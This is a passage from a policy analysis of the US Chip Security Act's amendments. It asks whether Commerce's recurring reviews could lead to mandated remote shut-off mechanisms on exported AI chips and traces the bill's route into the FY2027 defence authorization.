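The text lets Commerce require "enhanced" mechanisms that its reviews identify, or additional ones. The definition of a chip security mechanism covers any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, though the examples it gives are all ways of checking where chips are. If Commerce wanted to disable smuggled chips, it could argue that the general words include a shut-off, and that a shut-off would improve compliance with export law.

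An opponent could reply that all the examples are about detection, and that Congress probably would not have named kill switches if it had meant to allow them. That argument might win, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But the amendment also applies a section of the 2018 export law that exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute on court review of agencies. A company could still try to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but it would have narrower grounds than most challengers of agency decisions.

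The clause also applies only to its own section, and another line of the amendment leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. The licensing disclaimer in the June 2026 executive order was limited in the same way, and it didn't stop Commerce from restricting Anthropic's models under another law. To prevent a kill switch mandate, the clause would have to state that Commerce "may not require" kill switches under any law.

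The same clause also narrowed slightly, from covering mechanisms that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity in 2025 to covering only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it in 2026.

Chips inside the United States have firmer protection, though the clause that mentions them has the same weak wording. Commerce can require mechanisms only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so covering domestic chips would take new legislation or some other legal power. The mechanisms might still reach American data centres if manufacturers put the same firmware in every chip, but the Act would not require owners there to use it.

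### Reviews that look for additions

Under the 2026 amendment, Commerce must carry out a review within two years of the Act becoming law, then one a year for three more years. In each review, it must consider what "enhancements, if any" would improve the existing mechanisms. It must also examine protection against tampering and "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation. Workload verification would qualify, so Commerce could study it even though Congress had taken it off the list. After each review, Commerce has two years to impose the enhancements it identified.

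Regular reviews are sensible because the technology changes quickly and smugglers will be looking for weaknesses, but these reviews are mainly about what to add. Commerce must consider costs, effects on performance and new security flaws, but it has no duty to consider removing an existing mechanism. It can waive a requirement only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers haven't solved the problem of competing foreign chips. It must then give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

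If each of the four reviews had an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to a requirement that chips can be disabled remotely, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because the reviews wouldn't be independent. Still, a legislator who considers only the first review will underestimate the risk.

By the counterfactual test, some of that risk would exist without the Act. Commerce can already attach conditions to export licences, and could perhaps use them to require security mechanisms. But many exports of advanced chips to friendly countries don't need an individual licence, and the Act would cover those too. It would also give officials a new, recurring duty to look for further mechanisms.

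A legislator might be glad to see smuggled chips disabled and object only to giving officials the means to disable chips that a customer had bought legally, but the same mechanism would probably do both.

### Did the warnings work?

The 15 July 2025 revision of the Act no longer included workload checks or the modification of chips, and it extended the deadline for location checks from 180 days to a year. The revision came about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia and three weeks before Nvidia's post appeared, so the post can't have caused the removals. Rehman assumes that industry pressure led to the longer deadline, but the trade association's objection can't explain it, because the association didn't object until March 2026.

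Private lobbying may explain both changes. Companies had more than two months to complain after Cotton introduced the bill, and the kill-switch clause addresses the kind of complaint that Nvidia later made in public. The switch from "must" to "may" came after August 2025, so the public criticism could have contributed to it. Sponsors also had an ordinary reason to compromise, since a bill that frightened chipmakers' customers would have been harder to pass.

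If the warnings had an effect, they worked best on the items that were easiest to name. The sponsors removed workload verification and chip modification, which were specific enough to quote in a letter to Congress. The latest draft still includes the phrase "any other method", which was in the first draft and could let Commerce bring both back.

### The defence bill

By July 2026 the Act's best chance of becoming law was the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office republished, said the Senate's version would include the Act alongside the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose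 approval the three bills needed.

House Republicans then published the text of U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a Russian state news agency report, describes two of the bill's limits on sales. Shipments of certain chips to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and Commerce would have to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies based in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The report doesn't mention location checks or other chip security mechanisms, but a short article about sales to China could easily leave them out, so the bill may still include the Chip Security Act.

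If Congress enacted the June 2026 wording before the end of 2026, Commerce would have to require the first mechanisms on exported chips by the end of 2027. The four reviews would be due between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. Commerce could still impose new mechanisms in 2033, under a president elected after the law passed.
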